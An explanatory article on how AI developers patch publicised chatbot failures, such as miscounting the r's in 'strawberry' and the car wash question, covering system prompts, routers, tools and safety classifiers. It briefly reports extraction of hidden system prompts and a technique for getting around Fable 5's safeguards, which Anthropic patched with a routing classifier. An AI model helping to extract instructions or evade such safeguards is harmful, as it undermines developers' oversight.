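# How AI Developers Patch Publicized Failures, and How to Tell What the Systems Can Really Do

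## What happens after an AI failure goes viral?

A viral failure is a wrong or embarrassing output from an AI product that spreads widely online and leads many people to try the same question themselves. Most of the famous ones come from chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Once a failure has spread, the developer has good reason to get rid of it, and any change it makes to stop that one known failure is a patch. Some patches change the model, while others change only the software around it. Users may not be able to tell which kind was made, because they see only the new answer.

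Two viral questions, one from 2024 and one from 2026, are useful for studying patches because both are very easy and outsiders kept trying them for months.

### How many r's are in "strawberry"?

In the summer of 2024, chatbots usually answered that the word "strawberry" has two r's, when it has three. On 10 August the programmer who blogs as legoktm (2024), in *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*, quoted a chat in which ChatGPT counted one r in "straw" and two in "berry", added them to get three, and still said the whole word had two. GPT-4o, then a current ChatGPT model, also first answered two when he asked. By the end of the month the linguistics blog Language Log was collecting such exchanges in *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024). The novelist John Scalzi reported there that he could persuade a chatbot that the answer was three, but that it gave the wrong number when he asked again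 in the same conversation.

The standard explanation for why language models miscount the r's in "strawberry" is tokenization. Before text reaches a model, a program cuts it into tokens, which are chunks of one or more characters, and replaces each with a number. The model works on these numbers. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The input doesn't show that "berry" has two r's, so the model has to learn this from training text that happens to reveal spelling. It also has to learn the spelling of many different tokens for the same word, because the cut changes with capital letters, leading spaces and punctuation. Rabe and colleagues count 22 different tokens across one short list of ways to write "strawberry".

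Why the answer was two in particular is less clear, and the two explanations here are guesses. The trade site Dataconomy (2025) pointed out that the r's fall in two of the three tokens, and suggested that the model in effect counts tokens. A commenter on Language Log suggested that anyone who asks this in real life is probably unsure whether "berry" takes one r or two, and for that person "two" is the helpful reply.

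The first clear change came on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results over many attempts. The same day, the developer Liang (2024) noted in *Why ChatGPT Can't Count How Many Rs in Strawberry* that the preview version solved the puzzle. Reasoning at length plausibly helps because the model can write a word out letter by letter, which puts each letter in its own token. OpenAI certainly knew of the joke, since it had o1-preview decode a scrambled message that read "There are three R's in Strawberry," according to SiliconANGLE (2024). The project's code name had also been Strawberry, though OpenAI's Noam Brown called that a coincidence in a remark that the software developer Simon Willison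 (2024) reposted.

Other models caught up unevenly. Language Log's *The cosmic jam from whence it came* (2024) reported that GPT-4o still counted two r's in "strawberry" two weeks after o1 appeared. In December, Language Log's *AI counting again* (2024) found that one experimental version of Gemini 2.0 got the count wrong, while another version and xAI's Grok 2 got it right. Both successful models then badly miscounted the 50 e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence.

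In the most careful informal test, from August 2025, the blogger minimaxir (2025) asked ten models how many r's are in "strawberry", 100 times each and with no added instructions. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash scored perfectly. He then asked 274 times how many b's are in "blueberry". Most of the models still did well, but GPT-5 Chat, the conversational version of OpenAI's newest model at the time, often answered three instead of two. He inferred from the scores that developers had probably put the strawberry question into their training data, though no developer had confirmed this. The blueberry results also limit how much tokenization can explain, since it didn't stop most of the models from doing well. When another user, Kieran Healy, retyped the word in ways that produced single-letter tokens, GPT-5 still answered three.

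ChatGPT still failed at times. In December 2025 Dataconomy reported that the chatbot, now running GPT-5.2, again counted two r's in strawberry. On 28 April 2026 the official ChatGPT account on X announced "at long last" that it could count them. Within hours users replied with "cranberry", which also has three r's, and one of them got the answer one. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ... test* (2026), the reporter got three for strawberry and two for cranberry, and suspected that OpenAI had hard-coded the famous case. A few days later the blogger smileplease (2026) asked ChatGPT for the number of e's in strawberry and repeatedly got three, though there is only one. ChatGPT seems to have given the answer it had for the word, regardless of the letter, but the evidence is one person's screenshots. An unreliable general counting skill could also explain why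 it got strawberry right and cranberry wrong.

### Should I walk or drive to the car wash?

The second question appeared on Mastodon, a social network, on 15 February 2026. A user called Kévin told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash.

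Four days later Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one gateway, published a larger test. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich describes giving each model the same question with no other instructions, making it choose between "drive" and "walk", and providing a field for its reasoning. On one run each, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". Wunderlich then ran every model ten more times. Five were right every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4), 33 were never right, and 15 were right on some runs, including GPT-5 on seven of ten.

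Single runs were misleading in both directions. Sonar, from the search company Perplexity, passed its first run with an odd argument: walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-meter drive. In the repeat test it gave the same argument and chose "walk" all ten times. GLM-4.7 failed its single run, then passed six of ten. Ten runs is still a small sample, since random guessing would get seven or more right about one time in six. The results for the two extreme groups are reliable enough, but the ranking of models in the middle is not.

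Some people objected that humans would fail too, so Opper had Rapidata, a platform that collects human judgments, put the same forced choice to 10,000 people. Of these, 71.5% correctly chose "drive". In Wunderlich's ten-run scores, seven models beat that rate and 46 fell below it (his own text says 48). We can't tell from this figure whether the people who chose "walk" read the question differently or tapped a button without thinking.

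People also disputed whether the question was fair. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, by Euny Hong, describes two camps on social media, one that took the failures as proof that AI is not intelligent and another that blamed an unclear prompt. The question never states where the car is, which gives the second camp some support. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, treats the puzzle as a test of user intent, meaning what a person wants when they ask for something, and says that a deliberately unclear question invites a poor answer. Her colleague Chris Hay rejected the idea that the chatbot should ask what the user means, since it "would get annoying really quickly". He attributed most failures to smaller models or to models running with their extended reasoning switched off.

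The reasoning that Wunderlich logged counts against ambiguity as the main cause. The wrong answers repeated that 50 meters is a short distance and that walking saves fuel, rather than assuming that the car was already at the car wash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 even wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, then chose "walk", which is a mistake on any reading. However, more than a quarter of people also missed the question, so it is weak evidence of a failing peculiar to AI.

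Publicity did not make the failure go away quickly. Danilevsky told IBM that the example no longer works as a test because it is on Reddit and has "been learned." But in a later Opper poll, *I want to wash my car*, 37 of 50 models chose "walk". On 28 April, the ChatGPT account claimed success on this question too. When TechRadar's reporter tried it, however, ChatGPT running GPT-5.5 still recommended walking, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini and Grok both pointed out that the car had to come along.

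### Where a developer can make the change

Correcting a chatbot does not fix it for the next user. Danilevsky told IBM that a single correction would compete with many millions of other pieces of data, and that a model learns only when its developer runs a training cycle. A lasting change has to come from the developer, who can make it at several layers of the product.

The name "ChatGPT" can refer to a model or to a system. The model is the trained network alone, answering without tools or added instructions. The system is what a customer uses, which is the model plus the instructions, tools, routers and filters built into the product. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (Johnson and Hyland-Wood, 2024) makes the same distinction when it describes combining language models with other technologies to build full-featured systems. Opper and minimaxir sent bare questions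 through programming interfaces, which comes close to testing models. TechRadar's reporter tested systems by typing questions into finished chatbots. The two kinds of test can give different results without either being wrong.

**First training on web text.** A model starts by learning to predict the next token across a huge collection of writing. Jokes about the strawberry failure fill the web with pages stating that the word has three r's, and the next model trains on them, so a patch at this stage hardly needs anyone's decision. It is slow, though, because a model's training text ends months before its release. Willison's *GPT-5.2* (2025) gives an end date of 30 September 2024 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, released in August and November 2025, and 31 August 2025 for GPT-5.2, released that December. The lag therefore ranged from about three months to more than a year. Outsiders can see very little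 of what the training text contains. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) names only broad sources, such as the public internet, partners' data, and material from users and human trainers.

A developer can also change how the network takes in words. Rabe and colleagues added information about each token's letters to the numbers that represent the token, and trained small models with and without the addition on identical data. The unaltered version of their largest model counted two r's in "strawberry", and the altered version correctly counted three. On 2,450 letter-counting questions about other words, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4%. So the change improved letter counting, but the model that answered the famous question correctly still got nearly three quarters of the others wrong.

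In **post-training**, developers use example answers and rewards to shape a model's behavior after the first pass of training. A patch could be as narrow as the strawberry question itself, repeated with the right answer, or as broad as a million generated pairs of words and letters with a program to check each count. The narrow patch teaches the model one answer, while the broad one might teach it to count letters. Either normally reaches the public inside a new model version. On 5 May 2026, for instance, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant as the default for all ChatGPT users, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026). Users learn the new version's name but don't get the list of training examples.

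**The system prompt** is text that the developer places before every conversation to steer the model. To patch the strawberry failure, the developer could add a line such as "spell the word out before counting its letters". This requires no training, so the developer can add the line the same day and remove it just as easily. Outsiders can sometimes read the prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) includes a post by the academic Ethan Mollick showing a line that OpenAI had added to the prompt of Codex, its coding product, apparently to stop GPT-5.5 from bringing up goblins. Li and colleagues mention a study in which structured prompts raised accuracy on the car wash question, so this method can have some effect.

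Some products use a router to choose which model answers each question. When GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT, a router sent each query to either a slower reasoning model or a smaller, quicker one, without telling the user. A developer could patch letter-counting failures by routing those questions to the reasoning model. Neither model would change, and the only outward sign might be a longer wait. Routers also make it harder to tell what caused a failure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed a broken router for making GPT-5 seem "way dumber" in its first days, when the blueberry failures spread. But the router can't explain all of those failures, because minimaxir got the same errors when he queried GPT-5 Chat directly.

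**Tools.** A system can hand part of a task to ordinary software. GPT-4o had just given a count of two when legoktm told it to write and run a short Python program, which produced the right count. A developer could patch the failure by instructing or training the chatbot to do this unasked. Anyone can spot the patch if the interface displays the code. It works for any word, though it doesn't improve the model's own spelling.

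**Output filters.** Many products check a draft answer before the user receives it, mostly to block harmful material. For the strawberry question, the crudest version would be hard-coding in the strict sense, a rule that recognizes the question and returns a stored "three". A developer could ship it within hours, and outsiders could detect it only by changing the question. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. The cranberry failures are consistent with such a rule, but equally consistent with narrow post-training.

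**Feature switches.** The bluntest response is to turn a function off, which users will notice. This makes sense when the failure is limited to a feature that developers can disable separately, such as image generation. Letter counting can't be disabled that way, so the nearest equivalent would be making the chatbot decline to count letters.

How much a corrected answer reveals about a system depends on which layer the developer changed, so any publicized failure raises three questions. The first is whether the fix generalizes. A person who can count the r's in strawberry can also count them in cranberry, but a rule that stores the answer for strawberry won't help with other words. The second is whether outsiders can detect the fix. Developers rarely announce which layer they changed, and the answers themselves seldom contain clues, although Grok's reply to TechRadar did mention that the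 car wash question had become a popular test of people and AI. The third is what the later success shows. If a Python program produced the right count, the answer is useful to someone who needs letters counted, but the model alone might still answer two.

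## What do system prompt instructions against known failures achieve?

A language model chooses each new token based on all the text before it, so a system prompt can affect every answer. But an instruction in the prompt only makes some answers more likely, and the model may ignore it or follow it in a way nobody intended. The blogger Drew Breunig compares the system prompt to a program's settings or preferences, which is a little generous, since a setting reliably turns something on or off.

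Developers put up with this because a prompt is quick to change. In May 2025, the system prompt of Anthropic's new Claude 4 models included an instruction not to open a reply by calling the user's question good, great or fascinating. Breunig traces the instruction to an incident a few weeks earlier, when OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users so heavily that it made the news. He thinks this happened too late for Anthropic to train its new models against the same habit, so the company added the instruction instead. Anthropic gave no reason for it, but the timing is consistent with his explanation.

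### Claude's rules for counting and puzzles

The clearest published instructions against famous failures are in the system prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Simon Willison's *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (simonw, 2025) quotes two of them. When asked to count words, letters or characters, Claude had to work step by step, number each one, and answer only after finishing the count. When shown a classic puzzle, it had to begin by quoting every premise word for word, "to confirm it's not dealing with a new variant."

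The counting rule gets around tokenization, because a model that spells the word out can number the r's as it goes. The puzzle rule addresses a model's tendency to give the well-known solution to a riddle that appeared often in its training data, even after someone has changed the riddle so that the solution no longer fits. When the model copies out the premises, the changed words appear just before its answer. Neither rule names strawberry or any particular riddle, so both were patches for a type of question and could in principle have worked on other cases, such as counting the r's in cranberry.

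Breunig calls lines like these hotfixes, short instructions that hold off a known problem until the developer has a more robust repair. He and Willison both read the counting rule as a response to the strawberry question and others like it. They are very likely right, but neither reported how often Claude 3.7 failed with and without the rules, so we don't know how much the rules helped.

Three months later, both rules were gone from the Claude 4 prompt. Willison asked Claude Sonnet 4 how many r's are in "strawberry" and got the right answer both in the Claude app and through the programming interface (API). The API result is more informative because Anthropic's system prompt doesn't apply there, so the model must have got the count right by itself. Breunig also found that the new model passed, and concluded that Anthropic had "almost certainly" dealt with the old problems in post-training,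 using reinforcement learning.

That is a commentator's inference, and I would only accept part of it.

The strawberry result is weak evidence of a deliberate repair. Anthropic's training data for Claude 4 ran to March 2025, more than half a year after the joke had spread, so the model could have learned the answer from the web.

The puzzle rule is a clearer test, and the inference fails there. In the old riddle, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because he is the surgeon's son, and the solution is that the surgeon is his mother. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, wrote a version in which the surgeon is "emphatically male" and also the boy's father, which leaves nothing to solve. In both the app and the API, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that the boy must have two fathers. Willison then put the old puzzle rule back as a system prompt, and the model still got it wrong until he prodded it several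 more times. This is only one riddle and a handful of attempts, but it shows that Anthropic could drop a rule while the failure remained, and that the rule didn't prevent this failure even when it was present.

The Claude 4 prompt still contained one of the three Claude 3.7 "gotcha" lines Breunig had listed, a statement that Donald Trump became president on 20 January 2025, although he also wrote that all of the 3.7 hotfixes had gone. According to *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic removed the line only with Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge extends to January 2026. The reason for this deletion is fairly plain, because the newer training text covers the event.

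Other deletions are harder to interpret, because a developer may delete a rule when training has made it unnecessary, when it never worked, or just to shorten the prompt. The Opus 4.6 prompt banned the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The ban was gone from the Opus 4.7 prompt, and Willison presumed that the new model no longer overused them. It came back in September 2026 in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from a larger tier, with the explanation that such words sound disingenuous. Breunig, in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026), guessed that the habit was hard to train out or that someone had reported it too late.

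### What the archives reveal and hide

Outsiders can follow these changes because Anthropic publishes past versions of its prompts, going back to July 2024. As of April 2026, Willison knew of no other major AI lab that published the prompts of its chat products. He has copied Anthropic's versions into a public repository where anyone can compare them line by line.

The archive shows that a system can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic published the first prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, on 15 October 2025. It added a passage about users who insult Claude on 19 November (Willison, 2025) and revised the prompt again on 18 January 2026. The text that Anthropic marked as changed in January includes a paragraph on settings that users can turn on and off, which is unrelated to any viral failure. The latest version on Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts*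 (2026) dates from 9 November 2026. Someone who tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in the app in October 2025 and again a year later was therefore testing two different systems.

That latest version also shows that prompts are best at supplying missing facts. It contains a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Haiku 4.5 could not have learned this in training, since its reliable knowledge ends in January 2025. Anthropic put the same notice in the prompt for Claude Opus 5, and Willison said it was meant to prevent incorrect answers about the episode. It is harder to supply a missing skill this way, such as noticing that a riddle has changed.

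The archive leaves a lot out. Anthropic's *System prompts* page says that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. The archive also omits the descriptions of Claude's tools, which outsiders can see only by getting the model to repeat its instructions. Ásgeir Thor Johnson did this with Claude 3.7 and got a prompt of 16,739 words, nearly 80% of it about tools, by Breunig's count. Prompts obtained this way aren't perfectly reliable, and Johnson keeps several files of the same prompt because getting an exact copy is awkward.

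In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), Willison again found signs that published prompts are incomplete. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool that lets Claude end an abusive conversation. Yet when he asked Claude about the tool, it described detailed rules for using it and said they came from separate blocks of text that depend on which features are switched on. A product may therefore have a counting rule even if its published prompt doesn't include one. Asking the same question through the API, as Willison did with strawberry, gives much better evidence.

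The Fable 5.1 prompt, which Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces in full, has no rule about counting or puzzles. It was the newest Fable prompt until Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). The main additions of September 2026 concern copyright. Claude must not reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books, and must not draw known characters, logos or album covers, even by writing code to produce the picture.

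Willison guessed at why Anthropic added the lyrics passage and the drawing rules. He doubted it was a coincidence that the lyrics passage appeared within days of news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic over training on lyrics databases. For the drawing rules, he suggested that Fable might now be good enough at vector graphics for copying to become a problem. Anthropic has confirmed neither guess in the prompt itself. The unpublished Claude 4 search instructions that Willison quoted in May 2025 already banned quoting lyrics "in ANY form". The lawsuit may explain why Anthropic moved the ban into the core prompt and widened it, but the ban itself is more than a year older.

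### Two experiments on the car wash question

Only a controlled test can show whether an instruction works, because archives record just what the developer wrote. Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, ran two such tests on the car wash question after noticing that Jo's own interview-coaching product, InterviewMate, answered "drive" while the standalone chatbots answered "walk". InterviewMate's prompt had several parts, and Jo wanted to know which one was responsible.

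The first study, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), tested six combinations of instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 times each. It used the viral question with the distance raised from 50 to 100 meters. The most important ingredient was STAR, a template job applicants use to structure interview answers. It made the model write down the situation, task, action and result, in that order. The other ingredients were a role ("expert advisor"), a user profile, and simulated background notes of the kind a product might retrieve from a database. The profile described a user named Sarah, at home with her Honda Civic parked in the driveway.

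| Instructions before the question | "Drive" answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role | 0 |
| Role and profile | 6 |
| Role and STAR template | 17 |
| Role, template and profile | 19 |
| Role, template, profile and retrieved notes | 20 |

A gap as big as the one between the template (85%) and the profile (30%) would arise by chance only about one time in a thousand, according to Jo's significance test. The profile contained every fact needed for the right answer, but the model usually still recommended walking. The template added no facts about cars.

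Jo credits the "task" step. In all 17 correct answers, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones it had described it as getting the person there. Once the model has written "get your car to the car wash", the rest of the answer follows. The model apparently had the knowledge already. When Jo followed up the wrong answers with "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", the model with no instructions corrected itself 95% of the time, although Jo concedes that this question gives the answer away.

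Jo draws conclusions from the smaller differences that 20 trials can't support. The paper credits the profile with 10 percentage points on top of the template and the retrieved notes with another 5, but these gains are only two correct answers and one. Even the whole increase from 17 to 20 correct answers could easily be luck, since the same test gives a probability of about 0.23. Jo also argues, from just four failures, that the template makes wrong answers harder to correct.

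The second study undercut the reason for the first. In March 2026 InterviewMate itself began to answer "walk", partly because a software bug matched the car wash question to "tell me about yourself", which had the same number of characters. Jo fixed this and other bugs, but the model still recommended walking. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) therefore tested the same template in two settings on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the original ten-line prompt, the template produced "drive" in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a repeat. In InterviewMate's production prompt of more than 60 lines, it produced "drive" in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

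Even those six successes look doubtful. Jo also scored answers on whether they mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash, and only two of the six did.

Jo blames the order in which the model wrote its answer. The long prompt had accumulated instructions such as "Lead with specifics" and a target of 30 to 60 words, which push the model to give its conclusion first. In one manual trial, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk," went through the template, worked out that the car had to come along, and finished by recommending driving. The template led the model to the right answer, but too late for a user who read only the first line.

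This is a good explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The two prompts differed in length, template position, role and many individual instructions, and Jo never tested removing "Lead with specifics" alone. Jo also didn't run Sonnet 4.6 without instructions, so the study can't separate the template's effect from the new model's. A month later, TechRadar's reporter got "walk" from Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's own app, which suggests that the upgrade alone hadn't fixed the failure.

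In both studies, Jo tested only the car wash question on one family of models, so the results don't show that a structured template fixes reasoning in general. Jo also built the product in question. Software scored the answers by looking for phrases such as "should drive", and the choice of phrases mattered a great deal. An earlier version that looked only for the words "walk" and "drive" had classified every answer as ambiguous. Results of 0 and 100% leave little room for such errors, but the ones in between deserve more caution.

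### What the instructions cost

Each instruction adds little text. Claude's counting rule was 46 words long. But the developer has to send it with every conversation, including the vast majority in which nobody wants anything counted, and the rules add up. Breunig put the whole Claude 4 prompt at about 23,000 tokens, over 11% of the text the model could take in at once. Instructions can also slow answers. In Jo's first study, the median response time rose from 4.6 seconds without instructions to 7.9 seconds with the template, as expected when the model has to write out its reasoning first.

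Interference between rules is probably the more serious problem, and Jo's long prompt is an example. Jo notes that each line in it was reasonable for an interview coach. Jo's follow-up cites two studies with similar findings. In a 2025 experiment, Jaroslawicz and colleagues gave 20 leading models up to 500 simple instructions at once, and even the best model followed only 68% of them at the maximum. Tam and colleagues (2024) found that strict requirements on output format lowered reasoning performance by 10 to 30%. A developer who adds a line to fix one failure has to test the whole prompt again, because the older lines may stop working.

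Instructions can also affect unrelated answers. Willison observes that models tend to bring up whatever is in their system prompt, which is why Anthropic followed the line about Trump's election with another telling Claude not to mention it unless it was relevant. Breunig blames a rule against bullet points for some of the bad prose in Fable 5 and Opus 5, which he describes as bulleted lists without the bullets. In Fable 5.1, Anthropic loosened that rule and added a reason for the part it kept. It also replaced exact search counts with a general instruction to use as many searches as needed. Breunig suspects that the model had been taking the numbers too literally.

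This may be worse in newer models, because they follow instructions more closely. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the company had cut the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, by 80%. He added that examples "tend to constrain" the latest models. The chat prompt for Fable 5.1 nonetheless includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison made the same request, Claude offered him a skateboarding axolotl too.

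## When does a chat product answer with a tool instead of the model?

A language model on its own can only produce text. When ChatGPT or Claude runs a program or searches the web, the model writes a request, called a tool call, in a format that software outside the model can read, and that software does the work.

### From question to call to answer

The developer describes the tools in text that comes before the conversation, giving each tool's name, purpose and required inputs. In post-training, the developer also teaches the model a fixed format for calling tools. In a common format, a special token opens the call, the tool's name and inputs follow in JSON (a plain-text notation with labeled fields), and another token closes the call.

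Suppose a user asks for 48,317 times 2,906. The model writes a call that names the Python tool and gives `48317 * 2906` as the code to run. The surrounding software recognizes the tokens that mark the start and end of the call, runs the code, and adds the result, 140409202, to the conversation as text. The model continues from this longer text and writes that the answer is 140,409,202. The model had to recognize that the question needed a calculation, write the right expression, and copy the result correctly, but the Python tool did the multiplication.

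Letter counting works the same way. For the r's in "cranberry", the model writes `"cranberry".count("r")`, Python returns 3, and the model reports three. Tokenization no longer matters, because Python compares single characters. But the model can still write the wrong program. If the user types "Raspberry", the same code runs without an error but returns 2 instead of 3, because Python treats "R" and "r" as different characters.

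Researchers worked out this method in 2022 and 2023. In program-aided models, the language model writes its reasoning as a short program and an ordinary interpreter runs it. Toolformer, a 2023 system from Meta, showed that a model can learn to call tools by training on examples it generated itself. OpenAI added web browsing and Python to ChatGPT the same year.

### What sets the tool off

In the examples above, the developer can encourage tool use through training or the system prompt, but a tool runs only if the model writes a call.

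The surrounding software can also start a tool on its own. A simple rule might run a calculator whenever a message contains two numbers and a multiplication sign. A classifier, usually a small model that sorts messages into categories, can do the same job less rigidly. The software then adds the result to the input of the main model, which may not be able to call tools itself. Matching rules can misfire badly, as Jo's interview coach did when it mistook the car wash question for a different one.

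A router picks which model replies. That model may then answer from its own training or call a tool.

### Can the model make the call itself?

A model can write about using a tool without ever calling it, and a test can easily miss this. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) describes two small Spanish-language models that Santillana, an independent researcher, had trained for cybersecurity work. One had 662 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the other had 1.1 billion, but both had the same tokenizer and the same token for opening a tool call. They scored almost identically for tool use on his benchmark, 0.660 and 0.650, but in practice the smaller model wrote usable calls and he had never seen the larger one write any.

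The fault was in the scoring program, the "harness" in his title. It could give credit if the right tool's name appeared anywhere in the answer, so a model that only mentioned the tool in a sentence could pass.

Santillana replaced this score with a series of stricter checks. He first gave each model examples from its own training data, with the same tool descriptions and code he had used in training, and checked whether it produced a well-formed call. The smaller model did so on all six examples, while the larger one never did at any saved version he tried. He treated an exact copy of the training answer as possible memorization, and counted a call as evidence of skill only if its input was new and sensible.

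Next he looked at the probability that the larger model gave to the opening token at the point where a call should begin. It was between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, so the model had almost no tendency to start a call, despite a training phase of about six billion tokens meant to teach tool use.

Santillana then retrained the larger model for about three hours on one graphics processor, and wrote 238 new prompts with names, addresses and code numbers that were not in the training data. Of these, 166 needed a tool and 72 did not. When a prompt needed a tool, a model passed only if it picked the right one and supplied the right details.

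| Check | Smaller model | Larger model before retraining | Larger model after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original keyword score | 0.660 | 0.650 | not comparable |
| Well-formed calls on training examples, small sample | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 to 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Started a call on new prompts that needed one | 100% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Passed on those prompts | 42.8% | 0% | 53.6% |
| Answered without a call when the prompt only mentioned a command, address or vulnerability | 8.7% | 56.5% | 17.4% |

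The new prompts were necessary because the retrained model's results on its training examples looked like pure memorization. In a larger run on those examples, it copied the stored answer exactly in 243 of 246 calls, but it handled unseen details better than the smaller model did. Retraining hardly changed the larger model's weights that represent the opening token, so the improvement must have come from the rest of the network.

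In the last row, the 56.5% is misleading, because a model that never calls a tool can't call one by mistake. The other two figures show a real weakness. Both models called a tool for most prompts that contained a command or the code number of a software vulnerability, even when the user was only asking what it meant. No keyword rule was triggering the tool, though an outside observer could easily conclude that one was. So an outsider who sees a chatbot use a calculator whenever a number appears can't tell whether the software or the model is responsible.

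The paper is a preprint about the author's own two very small models, which differ in size and training as well as in behavior. Its main point about scoring doesn't depend on comparing them. But outsiders can use only the new prompts on ChatGPT or Claude, because the other checks need training data or internal probabilities that they don't have.

### What ChatGPT and Claude do now

The companies behind the big chat products document particular cases of tool use more than general rules. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) requires Claude to search the web when a user who isn't asking as a healthcare professional wants a medicine dose for a child. Claude must find the product's label and check it against an official copy. If it can't search or can't find the label, it must not give a number from memory. The model still starts the search, but Anthropic has left it very little choice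 because a small dosing error can harm a young child.

Claude's reliable knowledge stops at the end of May 2026. For later news, it gives the latest information it has and suggests web search. Users can switch web search and code execution on or off, so Claude may use a tool to answer a question in one chat but not in another. The published Opus 5 prompt has no rule about when to run code, although the unpublished tool descriptions may contain one.

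The clearest cases in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* are voice conversations. Since September 2026, ChatGPT Voice has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra to search or work through harder questions, and it speaks short phrases to tell the user it is searching. GPT-6 can also put a working calculator or bill splitter into a reply. The model writes the calculator, but ordinary software presumably does the arithmetic when the user enters new numbers.

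### Routers between models

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and 9to5Mac described automatic routing as its defining feature. Sam Altman said the router was broken at launch. If so, people who judged GPT-5 on its first day may have been judging mostly its smaller, faster model.

OpenAI kept the design for about a year, and its *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* still describes the product as "a single auto-switching system". OpenAI documented a setting for Enterprise and Edu customers that sent the router's reasoning requests to Thinking mini instead of the full Thinking model. Employees of two companies could therefore ask the same question on the same day and get answers from different models.

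On 14 September 2026, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from switching automatically from its fast Instant setting to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers. Those subscribers now choose the level themselves, and OpenAI says that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" won't change it. Business workspaces still have a setting for automatic thinking.

On the consumer plans, ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons, and it may also do so when a user reaches a usage limit. For example, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, subscribers to the $200 Pro plan who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance go automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort. A heavy user who tests ChatGPT late in the week could easily attribute the older model's mistakes to GPT-6.

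Anthropic uses safety classifiers to route some queries to a different model. When it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it sent queries on some topics to a less capable model, Opus 4.8, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Under the current arrangement, described in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, requests in biology, chemistry and the life sciences go to Opus 5, and requests about offensive hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8. The classifiers also cover attempts to copy Fable's abilities into another model and a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced AI. They check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch.

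The user sees a notice, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user turns off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a narrow set of higher-risk requests to Opus 5 and 5.5 also go to a weaker model or get no answer.

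Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes using this mechanism as a patch. After a report of a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the reported behavior and send such requests to Opus 4.8. The company considered the work the technique had unlocked routine and defensive. The classifier stops the known technique without changing Fable 5 itself, but it also blocks some harmless requests.

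In the published prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic explains, for the benefit of confused users, that they may have selected Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 and had their query redirected by a safeguard. Anthropic also includes a passage from its blog that Claude can quote, with the estimate that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The passage gives Opus 5 as the fallback, whereas the launch announcement gave Opus 4.8, so Anthropic has updated the wording since June. Because the prompt doesn't identify which conversations were redirected, the label on the reply is better evidence of a redirect than Claude's own explanation.

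### Is there hidden routing?

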